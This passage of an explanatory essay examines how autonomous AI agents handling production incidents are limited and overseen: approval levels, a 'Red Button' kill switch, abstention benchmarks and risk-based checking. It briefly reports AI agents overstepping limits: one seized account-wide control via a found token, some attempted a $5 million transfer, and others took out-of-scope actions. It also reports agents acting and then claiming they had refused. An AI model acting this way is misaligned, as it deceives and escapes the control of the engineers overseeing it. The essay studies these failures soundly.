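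Some Gold labels come from the engineers on call. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a description of the remedy, which the engineer accepts, changes or rejects. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its evaluation of CoreSec, a program that finds the causes of network incidents at Microsoft. The engineers who chose the official cause could see CoreSec's answer before deciding.

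### One proposed action

Suppose AI Operator wants to drain a cell, which means taking one group of servers out of the load balancer so that its traffic goes elsewhere. The agent can't run the command itself. It sends a request to a separate safety service called Actus, which handles it in five steps:

1. Actus turns the request into an exact plan, using a tool from an approved list.
2. It does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything.
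3. It checks that the action addresses an open incident, that it doesn't clash with other actions in progress, and that the remaining cells have enough capacity.
4. It assesses the current risk. If the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
5. It carries out the plan and keeps checking whether the mitigation worked.

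A drain that is safe at night can cause an overload in the afternoon. Suppose there are five cells, each able to handle 1,000 requests a second. At night each receives 600, so draining one raises the load on the other four to 750 each. At the afternoon peak each receives 850, so draining one would raise the load on the others to more than 1,060 each and overload them.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere. Agents get only the access they need, when they need it. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, had found a token that gave it control of the whole account.

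### What the limits let through

The capacity check doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so if the agent misunderstands a new kind of incident and drains the wrong cell, the drain won't help but shouldn't overload the other cells. Engineers can list the actions an agent may take and work out how much damage each could do, even though they can't list every possible incident. If an agent can take at most k actions before a person has to look, and no action can cause a loss greater than d, then its actions can cause a total loss of at most k × d, whatever the incident. The original fault may cause further losses while the agent tries to fix it.

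The hard part is knowing d. Suppose a malformed request from one customer crashes every server that tries to process it. The agent sees a cell failing and drains it. The other cells have plenty of capacity, so each drain passes every check, but it also moves the malformed request to a healthy cell, which then crashes too, making the outage larger.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how this problem arises in practice with rollbacks. When dozens of changes go live in quick succession, returning to the last version that worked may also remove security patches released since. They recommend switching off the faulty feature or quickly writing a fix instead.

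The safety service can also fail to detect that an incident is unusual. Its capacity check is wrong if the monitoring data are out of date. Its automatic downgrade to L2 requires a high risk score or an anomalous state, and a new combination of ordinary conditions may produce neither. An unseen incident may also look minor at first, and the agent can act alone while it does. In a large outage, the downgrade might send engineers more requests than they can answer, as happened to Waymo's staff.

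### The missing error rate

AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one that it diagnosed correctly and one that it got wrong, but they publish no error rate, either overall or on unfamiliar incidents. The improvements they report come from tools that assist people, so the figures don't show how often an agent acting alone makes things worse. One tool, which suggests a likely cause to the engineer, reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Another, which assembles a dashboard for each incident, reduced it by about 44% in the incidents it supports.

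Google could probably estimate the agent's error rate on unfamiliar incidents from its nightly tests. If 15% of incidents are the first of their type, as in the earlier Good–Turing example, a set of 1,000 recent incidents would contain about 150 of them. Google would have to score the agent on those 150 before anyone added lessons from them to the agent's instructions.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar agent at Meta found the exact root cause in 45% of scored investigations and gave a useful direction in 60%. The agent has supported several thousand incidents, and people still choose and carry out the mitigation. Incidents in which engineers used the agent took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, but this comparison was observational, so the incidents may have differed in other ways.

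Ghosh and colleagues are cautious because a plausible wrong answer can send engineers in the wrong direction and delay the mitigation. If an agent reports that it found nothing, the engineers just keep investigating. Ghosh and colleagues don't think telling a model to be careful solves this, so Diviner has to link its claims to current evidence, and it treats past incidents only as a source of ideas to test. It also has to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, because a query that timed out is no evidence that a symptom is absent.

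### An agent that mostly reads

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses a simpler limit, giving its agent read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information.

In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had ruled out several explanations, narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem, and posted this diagnosis with its evidence. The engineer on call read the report and decided what to do. One successful investigation, chosen by the team that built the system, doesn't show how often the agent is right.

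The agent has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. It keeps only an index of them in view and opens the full text when a ticket matches. After a novel incident, it drafts a new playbook or a change to an old one, and engineers review the draft. The agent can then use that playbook for the next such incident, provided that the draft is right and the incident really is the same. For ambiguous judgments, the system asks models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. Disagreement could help reveal an unfamiliar incident, although models trained on similar text may all give the same wrong answer.

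The read-only access gives more protection than the 96.9% figure alone suggests. In an investigation with 200 tool calls, the other 3.1% would be about six calls that changed something, and one destructive command can do serious damage. Reading carries some risk too. Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can overload monitoring services built for the pace of human queries, which would be especially unwelcome during an outage. But a wrong diagnosis from Kiro's agent can lead to a change in the live service only if an engineer accepts it.

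### Hochstein's objection

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) goes further, arguing that agents should respond first, fix what they can, and page a person only for something "genuinely novel". He says most alerts don't need an engineer, only someone who can read the telemetry and decide that nothing serious is wrong. Tane is building a company on this idea.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he worries that an agent facing a complex new incident will try to fix the problem without paging anyone and make it worse, perhaps several times. When people finally join, they will have to understand the original fault, everything the agents have done since, and how the two interact. They may even have to work against agents that are still trying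 to fix the problem.

Hochstein bases this on a general argument that a controller able to handle many different situations has to be complex, and that a complex controller is hard to predict. This matters mainly when the controller faces a situation it can't handle, because its unexpected behavior then becomes part of the emergency. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

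Google's Red Button answers the last part of this objection well, since it lets engineers stop the agents at once, but it doesn't help until somebody realizes that the agents are causing the problem.

*SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark with overlapping faults, gives some support to the rest, because some agents there left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. It also records whether each action was allowed and whether it was relevant. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets. But up to 35% of an agent's actions were permitted yet wrong in context, affecting parts of the system outside the incident it was meant to fix.

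Engineers who join late might find a large number of incident reports. In the benchmark, one agent went from filing about 13 reports in each two-minute turn to about 152 as the faults accumulated.

### Whether agents know when to stop

Tane's plan and AI Operator's escalation both require an agent to recognize when it should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a contradiction between two sources or a necessary tool that doesn't work, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

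The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were correct 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should not have. They were best at noticing that they lacked the right tools (67% of pairs) and worst at handling conflicting evidence (28%). The last score is worrying for incident response because contradictory signals are often the first hint that the obvious diagnosis is wrong.

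In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output. Similarly, some agents on SREGym noticed signs of the real cause but kept their first explanation. The models were also not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

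In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took the action and then said they had refused. An engineer who relied on such a report during an outage would look for the cause in the wrong place. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a simple external limit, the simulated account's insufficient balance, stopped them.

These results are only indirect evidence about unseen incidents, because the tasks were general office and computing work. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. Successive generations of Claude and Gemini models had become better at abstaining, though some GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become worse. The test may also be easier than a real incident in one respect, because each task contained a specific reason to stop. An unseen incident may have familiar symptoms but an unfamiliar cause, with no contradiction or broken tool.

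### Abstaining by rule

Designers can also base the decision to abstain on rules written by engineers instead of leaving it to the model. CoreSec, the Microsoft program, uses no language model. It looks for faults in five parts of the network, such as the cable between a server and its nearest switch. For each part, engineers have specified which measurements are essential, which are enough on their own to show whether that part is at fault, and which are only supporting evidence. If essential data are missing or the measurements conflict, CoreSec abstains, automatic mitigation stops, and an engineer receives a summary of what is known and what is missing.

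Gaikwad and Pandey report results from more than 700,000 incidents over three years. The previous system added up weighted scores and named the highest-scoring component as the cause, so it always gave an answer. Between 18% and 22% of its answers were wrong. CoreSec reduced this to below 1%, and its abstentions fell from 10% to 1.5% of incidents as engineers added data sources. Wrongly triggered mitigations fell by more than 80%. The evaluation was not blind, because the engineers saw CoreSec's answers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

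CoreSec can detect when it has too little evidence, but not necessarily when an incident is new. For example, one of its rules identifies a higher-level switch as the cause if at least two-thirds of the switches below it look unhealthy. A bad update that broke all the lower switches at once could produce the same pattern, and CoreSec might confidently identify the wrong device.

Another approach is to decide how carefully to check each action from the harm it could do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, multiply the probability p that an action is wrong by the severity c of the consequences. Their program then chooses among options such as acting at once, checking first, trying the action in a sandbox and asking a person. It picks the option with the lowest value of

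g × p × c + cost,

where g is the share of the risk that remains under that option, and the cost includes computing and human time.

Suppose that asking an engineer removes 96% of the risk and has a downside of 0.02, on a scale where the worst outcome is 1. The program should then ask whenever p × c, the chance of being wrong times the severity, is above about 0.021. For an action with a severity of 0.5 and an estimated 2% chance of being wrong, p × c is 0.01, so the agent acts alone. If the incident is new and the true chance is 40%, p × c is 0.2, almost ten times the threshold, but the program will still let the agent act if it uses the 2% estimate.

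In simulation, 7.0% of task sequences had a harmful side effect under CASEL, compared with 14.8% under a method that considered only uncertainty. But the share rose to 16.6% when Zhang and colleagues halved the estimated probability of failure, and to 18.8% when they halved the estimated severity. CASEL's mathematical guarantee holds only if the calibration data come from the same distribution as the incidents it is used on, so it doesn't cover types of incident missing from the data. The simulation can't show whether an agent would recognize an unseen incident, because it involved no real agents, assumed how well each kind of check works and never used the option to abstain.

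Zhang and colleagues' results do support considering whether an action can be undone. When they removed the options that depend on this, the harmful share rose to 15.5%. Deleting a storage volume is just as permanent in a new incident as in a familiar one, so a rule that requires approval for permanent actions applies even if nobody notices that the incident is new.

The same is true of a limit on failed attempts. Google could lower AI Operator to L2 as soon as a mitigation fails, so that an engineer joins after one failed remedy instead of several. This would wake engineers for some incidents that the agent would have solved on its second try. To test whether earlier help justifies waking engineers more often, a company could let an agent make several failed repairs in a synthetic incident and then hand the system to engineers. Comparing their recovery time with that of engineers who get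 the same fault before any agent has tried to repair it would measure the extra work that Hochstein fears.
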